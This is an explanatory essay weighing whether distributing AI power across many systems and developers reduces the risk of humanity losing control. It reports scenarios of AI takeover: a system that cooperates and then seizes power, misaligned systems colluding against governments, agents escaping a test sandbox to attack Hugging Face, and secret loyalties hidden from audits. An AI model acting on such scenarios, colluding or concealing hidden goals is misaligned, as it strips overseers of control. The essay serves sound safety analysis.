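# Does spreading AI power across many systems and developers protect humanity from losing control?

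## What the question asks and why the number of AI systems matters

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety is the study of how advanced AI systems could do serious harm and how people might prevent it. One long-standing worry in the field is that humans could permanently lose control of their future, either to AI systems or to a handful of people who command them. A popular answer is to spread AI power so that no single AI system, company or state can dominate the rest. In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026), the technologist and novelist Ramez Naam calls concentrated power the greatest risk and argues for broad access to many different AI models. He acknowledges that many AI safety thinkers would prefer a smaller set of models under tight control.

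Preventing any one AI system or developer from dominating protects people only if they stay in control when none dominates. The dispute is largely about whether they would, and several researchers doubt it. Rival AI systems might cooperate against people, or competition might push people out of important decisions without any system planning it. If either is likely, spreading power reduces the risk of domination by one system or developer but leaves these other risks in place or makes them worse.

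### The basic terms

In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a singleton as a world order with, at the top, one decision-making agency that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy. Both a world dictatorship and a democratic world republic would be singletons. Bostrom allows that singletons could be good, bad or neutral.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let one actor take over the world. In the discussion under KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group post on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, one reader gave the sixteenth-century Spanish conquests as an example, because a few hundred men with better technology twice brought down an empire of millions. Others objected that disease and many local allies also helped the Spaniards. Even with hindsight, it is hard to tell how much a technological lead contributed to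 a victory.

A multipolar world is one in which several AI systems or their owners hold comparable power and none can dominate the rest. The AI industry of mid-2026 is a rough example. Ajeya Cotra writes in *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026) that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been within a few months of one another in capability for the previous couple of years.

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. For example, a bank might want a trading program to make lawful profits, but the program ends up with the goal of making ever more money by any means. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), the philosopher Adam Bales uses a similar goal to show why the scope of an AI's aims matters. A system that always aims for more has a reason to treat even minor human interference as a threat.

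Human disempowerment is the lasting loss of humanity's ability to steer its own future, whoever or whatever holds the power instead. People could live comfortably under AI systems that set every budget and run every army, yet still be disempowered if no vote or protest could change society's course. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish permanent disempowerment from extinction, and count disempowerment as permanent only when people also have no realistic way to restore their influence.

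Bales further divides disempowerment into domination (AI holds illegitimate power over people), incapacitation (AI takes away people's capacity to build decent daily lives) and disenfranchisement (AI removes humanity's influence over where civilisation goes). Disenfranchisement is closest to the loss at stake in the dispute over spreading power. However, a human dictator who ran the whole world would not disenfranchise humanity in Bales's sense, since a human would still be deciding. The broader definition of disempowerment does cover this case, because nearly everyone else would have lost their say.

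Bales notes that it is unclear whether to count many running copies of an AI as many systems or as one. Who controls whom depends on the number of independent centres of power, meaning systems or owners that would actually resist one another. *Is This the Singularity?* describes a 2026 incident in which hundreds of AI agents, all on the same side, escaped a supposedly isolated test environment and coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, an online repository of AI models.

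### Why early writing imagined one winner

The expectation of a single winner grew out of the idea that AI would improve at runaway speed. The mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" in which machine intelligence would rapidly surpass human intelligence. In 1993 Vernor Vinge predicted that within thirty years people would be able to build superhuman machines capable of improving themselves.

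*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes the reasoning that leads people to expect a single winner, which it calls the dominance doctrine. In this account, AI systems take over most of the work of AI research, so the abilities of human experts no longer limit progress. From then on, any gap between the leader and the rest widens at an increasing rate. The leader uses its better AI to build weapons and defences that rivals cannot match, such as drone swarms or cyberattacks that disable an enemy's means of retaliation. It then forces the other AI programmes to stop, by threat or by attack, which makes its lead permanent.

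How much a head start matters depends on how fast AI improves. As an invented example, suppose one developer is three months ahead of another. If capability doubles every year, the leader's system is about 1.2 times as capable as the follower's. If capability doubles every month, it is eight times as capable. Cotra concludes that a company a few months ahead when AI begins to match human researchers could soon have systems vastly more powerful than its competitors'.

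Having such a lead does not necessarily mean using it. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* reports Bostrom's argument that many of the restraints on humans would not apply to an artificial system. For example, people are wary of staking everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, but an AI might not be.

Convenience probably also led researchers to concentrate on a single AI. A reader commenting on *A visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence* defended the book's focus on singletons on the grounds that worlds with many powerful agents may end up with just one within decades or centuries, and that a single agent is easier to analyse. This emphasis seems to have lasted. Jang's *Moltbook and the pluralist turn in AGI governance* cites a Google DeepMind paper's finding that almost all alignment research assumes general-purpose AI will arrive as one monolithic system,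 although market incentives favour many cheaper, specialised agents.

In the 2014 discussion, the AI researcher Paul Christiano doubted the one-winner picture. He argued that a team with a billion-dollar budget would still be smaller than the world's militaries even if its productivity rose 1,000-fold. He thought an economically dominant firm was more likely to have its assets confiscated than to get away with stealing the world's resources. He agreed that a very fast jump in capability could produce a decisive advantage, especially if it took the world by surprise, but he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional without such a jump.

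If the catastrophe people have in mind involves a winner, then preventing a winner looks like preventing the catastrophe. Bostrom himself supplied much of the reasoning for this view. When one state among many goes bad, others may overtake it, intervene in it or take in its emigrants, and their example may inspire reform. None of this can happen when a singleton goes bad, because "all the eggs are in one basket". *Multipolar AI is Underrated* adds that a single centre of power attracts ruthless people to compete for its top position, and that it would probably put less effort into catching deceptive AI than many rivals combined.

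But Bostrom's essay also lists problems that a world without a singleton may be unable to solve, including arms races and evolutionary pressures that lead a population to a terrible outcome. Preventing a singleton does not solve these problems. In *Two AI futures to choose from*, Naam presents a choice between a single superintelligence, built by whichever trustworthy people got there first, and a plural world that is messy in the way democracy is. He lists accidents, malicious use and unintended side effects as things that may go wrong in the plural world, but he leaves out the possibility that many AI systems together take control away from humans.

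### Four ways to lose control

In a one-system takeover, a single misaligned AI gains a decisive strategic advantage and disempowers humanity. Amadori and colleagues describe the classic version, in which a superintelligent system cooperates at first and then suddenly seizes power.

In a joint takeover, many misaligned AI systems disempower humans without any one system being in charge. The systems may cooperate or act separately. Cotra gives the example of AI systems that run the American and Chinese militaries and cooperate against both governments, despite having different goals.

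Gradual disempowerment can happen without a planned seizure of power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, states and cultures have stayed in line with human interests only because they needed human participation to thrive. As AI outcompetes people in one role after another, that need disappears, and anyone who resists replacing humans loses out to competitors who replace them.

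Even if AI does exactly what its controllers want, a small group of people could use it to seize control over everyone else. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) names three risk factors: AI workforces loyal only to an institution's leaders, secret loyalties that are hard to detect, and exclusive access to the capabilities that a coup would need. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), by the pseudonymous writer nonplus, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23%, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably obeys its controllers. That figure is based on gut estimates and a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates.

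### Four ways to spread power

Open release means publishing open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Closed models can be used only through their owner's service. RAND's *Settlement and Governance Behind the AI Frontier* describes open-weight models and millions of agents as already widespread and largely uncontrolled, so the remaining choice is mostly how far to extend open release to the most capable systems.

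A more modest proposal is to keep many laboratories competing at roughly the same level, whether or not they publish their models. Naam thinks several closed developers are much less risky than one, and that open weights add further protection.

Balance-of-power defence uses AI systems to watch and resist other AI systems. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro proposed a version in a 2007 talk, which a reader transcribed in the *Superintelligence* discussion. He said that humans would probably be too slow to monitor advanced AIs, but that AIs could monitor one another under a constitution that each had an interest in upholding. Cotra compares the need for such defences to police needing cars to catch criminals in cars, but she regards the resulting dependence on AI as extremely precarious.

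Personal AI delegates would be agents that negotiate, decide or act for one person and answer to that person. In Imagining the Digital Future's *The Essays–Chapter 3*, Doc Searls argues that people need "personal AI" to take part in digital society with full agency. The hope is that ordinary people could then defend their interests against companies and governments that have their own AI.

### Splitting the risk in two

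Write D for human disempowerment and S for the formation of a singleton. The probability of disempowerment then splits into two terms:

P(D) = P(S)·P(D|S) + (1 − P(S))·P(D|not S)

Here P(D|S) is the probability of disempowerment if a singleton forms, and P(D|not S) is the probability if none does. The formula is an identity of probability theory, so it holds whatever one believes about AI. P(D|S) can be well below 1, because a democratic world republic would count as a singleton.

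The first term covers takeover by a single AI system, as well as a human power grab that puts one group in control of the world. Joint takeover and gradual disempowerment belong mostly to the second. AI systems that had defeated humanity together might later merge into a singleton, so the cleanest rule is to count S only where one agency gains control of the world before humans lose control, or by taking it from them. The time period also matters. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that a singleton will form eventually, so a policy might only postpone one.

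Open release and competition among laboratories are mainly meant to lower P(S). Balance-of-power defence is meant to lower both P(S) and P(D|not S), because AI systems that check one another might stop a would-be winner and restrain the rest. Personal delegates are mainly meant to lower P(D|not S) by keeping individuals influential in a world of many AIs.

The numbers in this table are invented and serve only to show how the terms interact.

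| Case | Chance of a singleton | Risk if one forms | Risk if none forms | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.29 |
| Policy makes a singleton less likely | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.23 |
| Same policy also makes the multipolar world more dangerous | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.32 |

With no policy, the total risk is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.29. Cutting the chance of a singleton to 0.1 lowers the total to 0.05 + 0.18 = 0.23. But if the same policy also raises the risk in a world without a singleton to 0.3, the total becomes 0.05 + 0.27 = 0.32. That is worse than doing nothing, even though the policy made a singleton much less likely, as its supporters promised. On these figures, the benefit disappears once P(D|not S) passes about 0.27. Anyone judging a plan to spread AI power therefore has to consider its effect on both terms.

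Cotra identifies one way a policy could have this side effect. Keeping several companies at the same level of capability tightens the race between them, which leaves less slack for aligning and controlling AI. That would raise P(D|not S). It could also raise P(D|S), because a company that still pulled ahead would have neglected some safety work to do so.

The benefit also depends on the difference between the two conditional risks. If they are 0.5 and 0.2, each ten-point cut in the chance of a singleton lowers the total risk by three points. Amadori and colleagues describe another school of thought, the extinction doctrine, which holds that humanity will probably lose control of superintelligence because the techniques for controlling it will not be ready in time. Someone with this view might put the two risks at 0.9 and 0.85, in which case cutting the chance of a singleton from 0.3 to 0.1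 lowers the total by only one point. If a world of many AIs is more dangerous than a singleton, making a singleton less likely raises the total risk even when the policy has no side effects.

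## The case for spreading AI power widely

People who want to spread AI power widely would reject those last figures. They think a world under one AI system, company or government would be far more dangerous than a world with many, so they would accept a fair amount of accident and misuse to make that outcome less likely. They give four main reasons. First, nobody outside a concentrated power can correct it. Second, having many diverse systems removes the single point of failure. Third, rivals expose one another's faults and deceptions. Fourth, when one side seems close to a monopoly, its rivals have a reason to attack first. These reasons are largely independent, so someone who doubts that AI systems would police one another can still favour distribution out of fear of a dictator.

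### Power that nobody outside can correct

Naam (2026), in *Plural AI*, an interview with the publication Superalignment, traces his politics to Egypt, which his family left when he was three. His father learned how much the Egyptian dictatorship had lied to its citizens only when he reached America and read uncensored books. He could find out because he had another country to go to. Under a world government that lied in the same way, people would have nowhere to emigrate to and no foreign press to read. The interviewers call a singleton an "uncorrectable monopoly".

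*Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay about the work of the Foresight Institute, which funds decentralised AI projects, adds that central control could go wrong even without a tyrant. It could permanently fix values that much of the world rejects. Large institutions also tend to drift from their purpose and stifle progress. The essay's example is institutional review boards, the committees that approve research on human subjects.

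Naam argued earlier that those who want to restrict access bear the burden of proof. In his view, more than a century of history supports the fear of concentrated power, while the fear of runaway AI rests mostly on thought experiments with unproven assumptions. That history is good evidence about concentrated human power, but it is much weaker evidence about whether humans would keep control of a plural society once machines are its most capable members. Naam is therefore also extrapolating when he addresses that question.

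Naam thinks AI belongs with the printing press, the internet and the mobile phone, not with nuclear weapons. To show how rulers react to such technologies, he read his interviewers a papal bull of 1501, in which Alexander VI warned that printing could spread serious evils and said the Church must therefore keep full control of the presses. Naam argues that the Pope was right to be afraid, but that the danger was to the Church, not to the world. Within a few decades, Martin Luther's printed theses had circulated across Germany and broken Rome's monopoly.

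The story is a good reason to distrust people in power who call a technology too dangerous to share. But they could have selfish motives and still be right about the danger. A reader of Naam's earlier essay objected that variety is not automatically good, and asked him to picture a world with many kinds of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

Other supporters of divided power reject the printing-press comparison. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues that the press amplified human speech, whereas some AI systems now exercise power directly. Such systems screen job applicants, decide who gets loans and execute trades with very little human involvement. If this is right, distributing AI systems gives people new abilities but also adds new holders of power to society.

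Naam said that to change his mind, he would have to believe that "an AI model by itself could pose a material extinction risk". This concession makes his position depend on evidence about AI systems, but the test is narrow. In a joint takeover, each model might be harmless alone and dangerous only in combination with others. Gradual disempowerment could happen without any model attacking anyone and without people dying out. Evidence for either would not meet Naam's condition, at least if "by itself" means "without other AI systems". He may have meant "without a malicious human", and then a joint takeover might count.

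### Why AI could let a few people seize a country

This camp most fears a power grab by humans. Rulers have always needed helpers, and helpers can refuse. Soldiers might not fire on a crowd, officials might resign or leak documents, and workers might strike. *Liberty by Design* describes this as the ultimate power of ordinary people over companies, governments and armies, because an institution fails if they leave it. Once AI does the work, the institution can keep running without them.

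Davidson and colleagues examine what happens when AI surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. They begin with the size of the workforce. By 2030, on the estimate they use, the largest AI company will have computing power of about 10²³ operations per second. Estimates for the human brain run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI becomes as efficient as the brain, the number of human-equivalent copies that the company could run is therefore between

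10²³ / 10¹⁷ = 10⁶ and 10²³ / 10¹³ = 10¹⁰

or between one million and ten billion. The range is enormous, and the assumption about efficiency could turn out to be wrong. But even the low end dwarfs the forces that have carried out some successful coups. Sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out Ghana's coup of 1981. Small forces can win when everyone else stays out of the way, so a plotter would not need to control the whole of an automated army.

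An army could become loyal to one person without anyone planning a coup. In one scenario, a military under pressure from a foreign rival buys robots that its suppliers have trained to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies which takes priority. When the head of state gives an illegal order, the robots sometimes carry it out, though human soldiers might have refused.

A secret loyalty would begin earlier, inside an AI company. A chief executive whose AI systems already do most of the research could order them to give the next generation a hidden allegiance to him. Each generation would build the same allegiance into its successor, until systems loyal to him were running weapons. Davidson and colleagues cite an experiment in which auditors looked for a hidden objective in a model. Teams with access to the training data found it, but a team that could only query the model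 did not. A government that buys a finished system and tests it only from outside would have the same limited access as the team that failed.

Exclusive access to the best AI would be dangerous even if no government automated its army completely. A small group with far better hacking tools than anyone else could take over whatever military systems others had deployed, or it could design and manufacture its own weapons in secret. Today, building an army takes so many people and so much time that somebody notices, but automated laboratories and factories would remove most of the people who might report it. After seizing power, the new rulers could replace even their own supporters with AI.

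Davidson and colleagues think a coup is significantly more likely if there is only one leading AI project, but they still see serious danger with several competing projects, because one executive or head of state could control what happens inside any of them. So they want to divide power within institutions as well as between them. For example, no single person should command enough military AI to stage a coup, and armies should use AI from more than one developer.

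They would widely share AI that gives strategic advice, but give powerful hacking tools first to the people who secure critical systems. They would keep weapons research out of public hands and have several government bodies oversee it. They acknowledge that a single central project could reduce racing between developers, invest more in safety and protect its models better against theft. They think the danger of a coup is a reason against centralisation, but not a decisive one.

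Preventing human power grabs might also prevent some AI takeovers. A commenter on a post by Davidson and colleagues argued that anyone attempting an AI-enabled coup has to trust AI systems to seize power, with few humans available to control them. If those systems were misaligned, they could easily keep the power for themselves.

### Many systems instead of one

If an army, a tax office and an electricity grid run on one company's AI, a single flaw or hidden loyalty in it can affect all three at once. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* adds that a sole provider would be a very attractive target for attack and extortion.

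The essay takes its model of a better design from computer security. The operating-system core seL4 gives each software component access only to the memory and functions that someone has explicitly granted it, so an attacker who breaks into one component does not automatically control the rest. Engineers used seL4 to protect autonomous systems that then withstood a challenge by DARPA, the American military research agency. The hope is that a society could contain the failure of one AI system in the same way.

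But each added system is another that could fail. Suppose, for illustration, that each AI system independently has a 10% chance of being misaligned. Going from one system to ten raises the chance that at least one is misaligned from 10% to about 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰). But at least one of the ten is almost certain to be aligned. A reader replying to the essay pointed out both effects.

Whether diversity helps therefore depends on what one bad system can do. Ten systems are much safer than one if the nine sound ones can contain the bad one, but more dangerous if the bad one can release an engineered pathogen before anyone reacts. The same reader was fairly hopeful about conflicts between AI systems, suggesting that people might be unable to defeat a superintelligence alone but could still tip the balance by siding with one of two that were fighting each other.

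### Rivals that check each other

Checking an advanced AI system takes expertise comparable to its developer's. Davidson and colleagues argue that if one project is far ahead, no outsider knows enough to audit its systems properly. The project's own audits would also be unreliable, because the AI systems conducting them might share the hidden loyalties the audits are meant to detect. If several projects were at a similar level, one developer's systems could monitor another's where the stakes were high.

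Naam would like the whole AI community to use each other's AIs this way. A company that finds a dangerous fault in a competitor's product has a commercial reason to publicise it, even if the company isn't especially public-spirited. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* extends the argument to ordinary users, who have often found problems that developers' extensive testing missed. It argues for earlier and more meaningful public access to models, and for rewarding people who use AI to discover vulnerabilities.

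Diversity might also make it easier to trust what AI systems report. In a safety technique called debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a human judges. If both systems come from the same developer, they may share a reason to mislead the judge. The reader who commented on the essay thought that systems with unrelated designs would be less likely to collude.

These checks can detect a faulty system, but to protect people, someone must also be able to repair it or shut it down. That is easier when a company runs the model on its own servers than when thousands of people have downloaded it. The inspection argument therefore supports having several capable developers more clearly than it supports open release.

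### The temptation to strike first

The fourth argument concerns the risk of war before any power achieves supremacy through AI. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* points out that many rival powers already have weapons that could destroy civilisation. If one of them seemed about to gain permanent supremacy through AI, others might attack while they still could. The essay cites a projected 30% chance that China invades Taiwan by 2030 and raises the possibility that visible American supremacy in AI could itself start a war.

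A simple model makes the reasoning clearer. Let q be the rival's estimate of the chance that the leader will come to dominate it, L the loss it would suffer under domination, C the cost of a war, and w the chance that an attack would stop the leader's project. Ignoring everything else, attacking looks worthwhile when

w × q × L > C

With the invented values L = 100, C = 40 and w = 0.8, the rival attacks once q exceeds 0.5. The leader's intentions matter only through their effect on q, so a country with no wish to dominate others could provoke an attack by appearing able to. Spreading AI power is supposed to keep q low for every country.

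Spreading AI power might not keep q low for long. The essay's own list of multipolar risks includes the constant possibility that one of many AI actors attempts a takeover. With many actors, each attempt may look less likely to succeed, but more of them are watching one another for signs of an attempt. Still, the argument covers a harm that the formula in the previous section leaves out. A war over who will control AI could kill millions of people before any singleton forms.

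### Designs for dividing power

There are many alternatives to a monopoly. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) distinguishes an oligopoly, in which a few AIs compete in a semi-stable balance, from a "fully diluted" world of almost infinitely many AIs. A handful of closed laboratories would produce something like the oligopoly, while the open-weight models that Naam also wants would move the world closer to full dilution.

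Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, argues in *Balance of Power* (2025) that economies of scale favour whoever is already large, so advantages build up over time. He thinks societies should counter this by spreading control over technology as well as its use. He also supports defensive acceleration, which means deliberately speeding up protective technologies, to make a world with many powerful actors safer.

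Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues treat certain advanced AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside the people, the state and private enterprises. This describes what the systems do, and isn't a claim that AI is conscious or deserves the rights of a person. They track five kinds of power among the four actors: economic, epistemic (over knowledge), narrative, authoritative and physical. They propose a federal arrangement, similar to a constitution, with many centres of authority, in which each kind of actor can check the others.

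This approach would catch problems that counting companies would miss. A country could have ten AI developers in fierce competition while its courts, hospitals and newspapers all deferred to AI judgement. No developer would dominate, but a great deal of power would have moved from people to AI systems. A large limitation of the proposal is that it relies on the institutions of liberal democracies with market economies. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues leave authoritarian states for a separate inquiry, but any plan to spread AI power across the world would have to deal with those states too.

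### What the case assumes

The case for spreading AI power is strongest if most AI systems are obedient, because a few rogue systems would then face a large majority that still served people. If many systems are misaligned, they need at least to have separate aims and be unable to cooperate against humans. Otherwise they could act as a single opponent. According to *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, a recognisable continuation of today's economy would require many independent agents, mostly AIs, to trade peacefully under human governments, laws and property rights.

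Checks and balances between humans work partly because each person is limited and needs other people's help to become powerful. An AI system that can copy itself and coordinate its copies needs allies less, so others have fewer chances to notice it gaining power and stop it. Human institutions would also find it hard to enforce rules against AI systems more capable than their own staff.

Defenders must also be able to keep up with attackers. Naam thinks defenders have the long-term advantage in software, but he expects intrusions to get worse in the near future because attackers adapt quickly and defenders take time to deploy new tools. He wants broad access partly to close that gap. He also notes that many current attackers use closed commercial models by bypassing their safeguards, so keeping models closed does not stop attackers from using them. The defenders' advantage in software may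 not carry over to biology, because a company can patch millions of computers overnight, whereas developing a vaccine and giving it to millions of people takes far longer.

Finally, the case depends on no developer being able to pull far ahead. The interviewers credit Naam with the argument that language models lack the lock-in that protected older software monopolies, since customers can switch between them very easily. That is a reason to doubt that one company will capture all the customers, but a weaker reason to doubt that one will take the lead in capability, because a developer whose AI automates its research could keep improving without selling anything. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate by Davidson of a 40% chance that software improvements alone would bring three years' worth of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research. Three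 years is roughly the gap between GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and ChatGPT. If that happened, a rival four months behind would have little hope of auditing the leader's systems, let alone restraining them.

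## The case for keeping the most powerful AI in few, supervised hands

Many people who want to restrict advanced AI also fear a monopoly. They disagree with Naam about what happens when thousands or millions of people gain the means of mass killing. A society that can survive widespread chatbot use might not survive many people owning a system that can design a plague. Advocates of restriction would therefore leave the most dangerous systems with a few closely supervised governments or developers.

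### When one more holder is one too many

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far the balls have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided one by luck. An atomic bomb, for example, needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. If a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough, no government could have confiscated all the glass and metal in the world, and secrecy would have failed because other physicists would have rediscovered the method.

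Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from committing illegal acts, and no global body can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Devastation here means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

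He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would cause mass destruction if they could, whatever the penalty. Take exactly one in a million, and give the capability to n people chosen at random. The chance that at least one of them would use it is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ

If one person in a million is dangerous, the chance that a random group of holders includes at least one dangerous person is about 0.1% for a thousand holders, 63% for a million, and almost 100% for ten million. Real holders would not be a random sample, and screening could remove some dangerous people, but only while there are few enough holders to screen. Bostrom suggests, for example, that a few closely monitored companies could synthesise DNA for customers, so that nobody could buy a machine and do it at home.

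Making people less violent would do little to protect civilisation. Nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate it with some future technology. If that number is equally likely to fall anywhere on a logarithmic scale spanning four orders of magnitude, halving the number of would-be attackers prevents disaster in only about 7.5% of cases (log₁₀ 2 ÷ 4). Bostrom's rough estimate is 5% to 10%.

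The harm a technology can do in a single use matters as much as the number of people who have it. If a semi-skilled team of five needed a year to build one crude nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a pathogen that killed billions after a single release, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years. Nine sound AI systems could not prevent such a disaster by containing a tenth bad one, because they would contain it too late.

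Protection against every such technology would require extreme measures. To illustrate what this might take, Bostrom imagines a world in which everyone wears a "freedom tag", a collar with cameras and microphones whose recordings AI checks in real time. The system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. Bostrom warns that a world government with such powers would be a single point of failure. But he also expects that after a few major cities were destroyed, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Opponents of concentrated power therefore also have reason to fear misuse, since one successful attack could bring about the surveillance state they want to prevent.

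### A balance among states, with terrorists shut out

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) applies similar reasoning to AI. It cites Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000 with sarin gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. The cult had limited expertise, and AI could give a similar group the knowledge the cult lacked. The paper proposes a combination of deterrence between great powers, denial of dangerous capabilities to small actors, and competition for economic and military strength.

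Deterrence starts from the observation that a race to superintelligence threatens a country's rivals whether or not it goes well. If the country loses control of its AI, everyone is in danger. If it keeps control, it can use the AI against them. Rivals therefore have good reason to disable the project first. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They set out a ladder of increasingly severe measures:

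- spying on the developers' devices and messages
- covertly degrading training runs
- openly attacking data centres or their power plants through computer networks
- bombing them
- threatening targets unrelated to AI

They say they are describing incentives that states already have, and that they are not calling for attacks.

Terrorists are harder to deter, so the plan tries to keep dangerous capabilities out of their reach. Sellers of advanced chips would need licences that record where each chip goes, and firmware could let a chip estimate its location from signal delays and shut down if it is in the wrong country. Developers would verify customers before giving them access to hazardous biological knowledge. States would agree never to release the weights of a model with the skills of an expert virologist, because nobody can recall published weights. This part of the plan works only as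 long as dangerous AI needs hardware that governments can track.

The competitive part includes building more drones and making chips at home, so that a blockade of Taiwan could not cut off the chip supply. It also includes rules that tie every AI agent to a responsible human or company.

Hendrycks and colleagues call the whole plan a "Multipolar Strategy". They reject both giving weaponisable models to everyone and letting a single state hold a monopoly. They do not try to secure developers' secrets against rival superpowers, partly because doing so could take years and would drive away the many Chinese researchers in American laboratories. To spread some economic power more widely, they suggest giving each citizen a key to a share of computing power that only that citizen could use or lease out. Citizens could then withhold their computing power, much as workers can withhold their labour.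 Like supporters of wide distribution, Hendrycks and colleagues oppose a single winner, but they would allow far fewer people to hold the most dangerous systems.

The plan is weaker against gradual disempowerment, which Hendrycks and colleagues also warn of. They propose giving AI agents a duty of loyalty to their users and helping people with better forecasts. But a loyal agent might well tell a manager that her company will fail unless she hands over more decisions, and might be right.

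### What deterrence by sabotage needs

Deterrence works if a government considering a dash for superintelligence expects the attempt to cost more than it gains. Let d be the chance that rivals notice in time, a the chance that they then attack, and s the chance that the attack stops the project. The chance of being stopped is p = d × a × s. Let K be the loss from a sabotaged project and G the gain from a successful one. Ignoring the danger that the AI itself escapes control, the government holds back when

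p × K > (1 − p) × G

If d, a and s are each given an invented value of 0.8, p is 0.512, so K must be at least 0.95 times G. If the chance of detection, d, falls to 0.4, K must be at least about 2.9 times G. Someone who expects superintelligence to bring lasting supremacy may think no loss is that large.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliably watching a rival's progress is harder than the plan's designers acknowledge. Satellites can photograph a new data centre but not a better training algorithm, which might let a smaller, less conspicuous site do the same work. Hendrycks and colleagues rely heavily on espionage, and they also hope that AI inspectors could one day examine a rival's code on site and report only whether it complies with an agreement.

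The threat must also be believable. A government might hesitate to bomb a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons, so Hendrycks and colleagues prefer cyberattacks. Training runs often fail by accident, which gives saboteurs cover. But a victim that blames a software bug has no reason to fear the next attack, so covert sabotage can delay a project without deterring anyone.

Hendrycks and colleagues also want states to agree not to fortify their data centres, so that the sites stay vulnerable to attack. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar agreement in 1972, when they limited their missile defences because a country that felt safe from retaliation might strike first. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that building a data centre underground can take three to five times as long as ordinary construction, and that rivals could sabotage the site in the meantime.

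Finally, states need to recognise the same point at which AI progress becomes too dangerous. Fully automated AI research is the obvious candidate, but a company could automate a tenth of its research, then a quarter, then half, and no single step might seem worth a war. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compares the plan with Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 call for an international moratorium enforced, if necessary, by air strikes on rogue data centres. Such enforcement assumes that outsiders can detect a project's progress early enough that stopping it would prevent smarter-than-human AI. If the crucial advance is an idea, it may survive the destruction of the data centre.

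Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, is sceptical of using threats of sabotage to deter states from seeking AI dominance. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* defends the idea on the grounds that a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists might develop weapons that defeat even nuclear deterrence, so its rivals have a strong incentive to threaten sabotage. This convincingly explains why states would want to stop one another, but it does not show that they would notice a rival's progress in time, or that the fighting would stay limited to data centres.

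### One project or several

A more centralised plan would merge the leading Western developers into one project, perhaps run by a government or an alliance. Fewer developers could then build a misaligned system. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, examines the idea in detail. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people.

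A merged project would have no Western competitor to beat, so it could spend longer on safety. It could also pool its members' computing power and move further ahead of China. A large lead would give it time to pause between human-level AI and superintelligence, so going faster at first might let it go more slowly later. Security might also improve, because spies would have fewer organisations to break into and the government could give the project its best protection.

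Each of these benefits could disappear. China might merge its own developers in response, try harder to steal the model, or blockade Taiwan to cut off American chips. If the project began out of fear of China, politicians might refuse to let it pause. A large enough project could also have more staff and buildings to protect than the separate companies did.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has proposed a "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues think rivals' reactions would ruin the plan. They argue that satellites would easily spot the project's facility, and that China would not wait quietly for the United States to either dominate it or lose control of the AI.

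Davidson and Hadshar worry more about a coup from within the project. The project would be closely tied to a single government and harder for outsiders to check. A charter could require it to sell access to its models and submit to outside checks. But while competing companies must offer good products to survive, a monopoly would do so only because a rule required it, and it might later become powerful enough to ignore that rule.

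Forethought considers the balance very unclear and thinks centralisation is probably harmful overall. Davidson and Hadshar put the chance of catastrophe from misalignment below 10%, and acknowledge that a higher risk of AI takeover could outweigh the danger of concentrated power. Someone who thinks a hurried race would probably lead to misalignment could accept most of their analysis and still prefer a single project, if it slowed the race.

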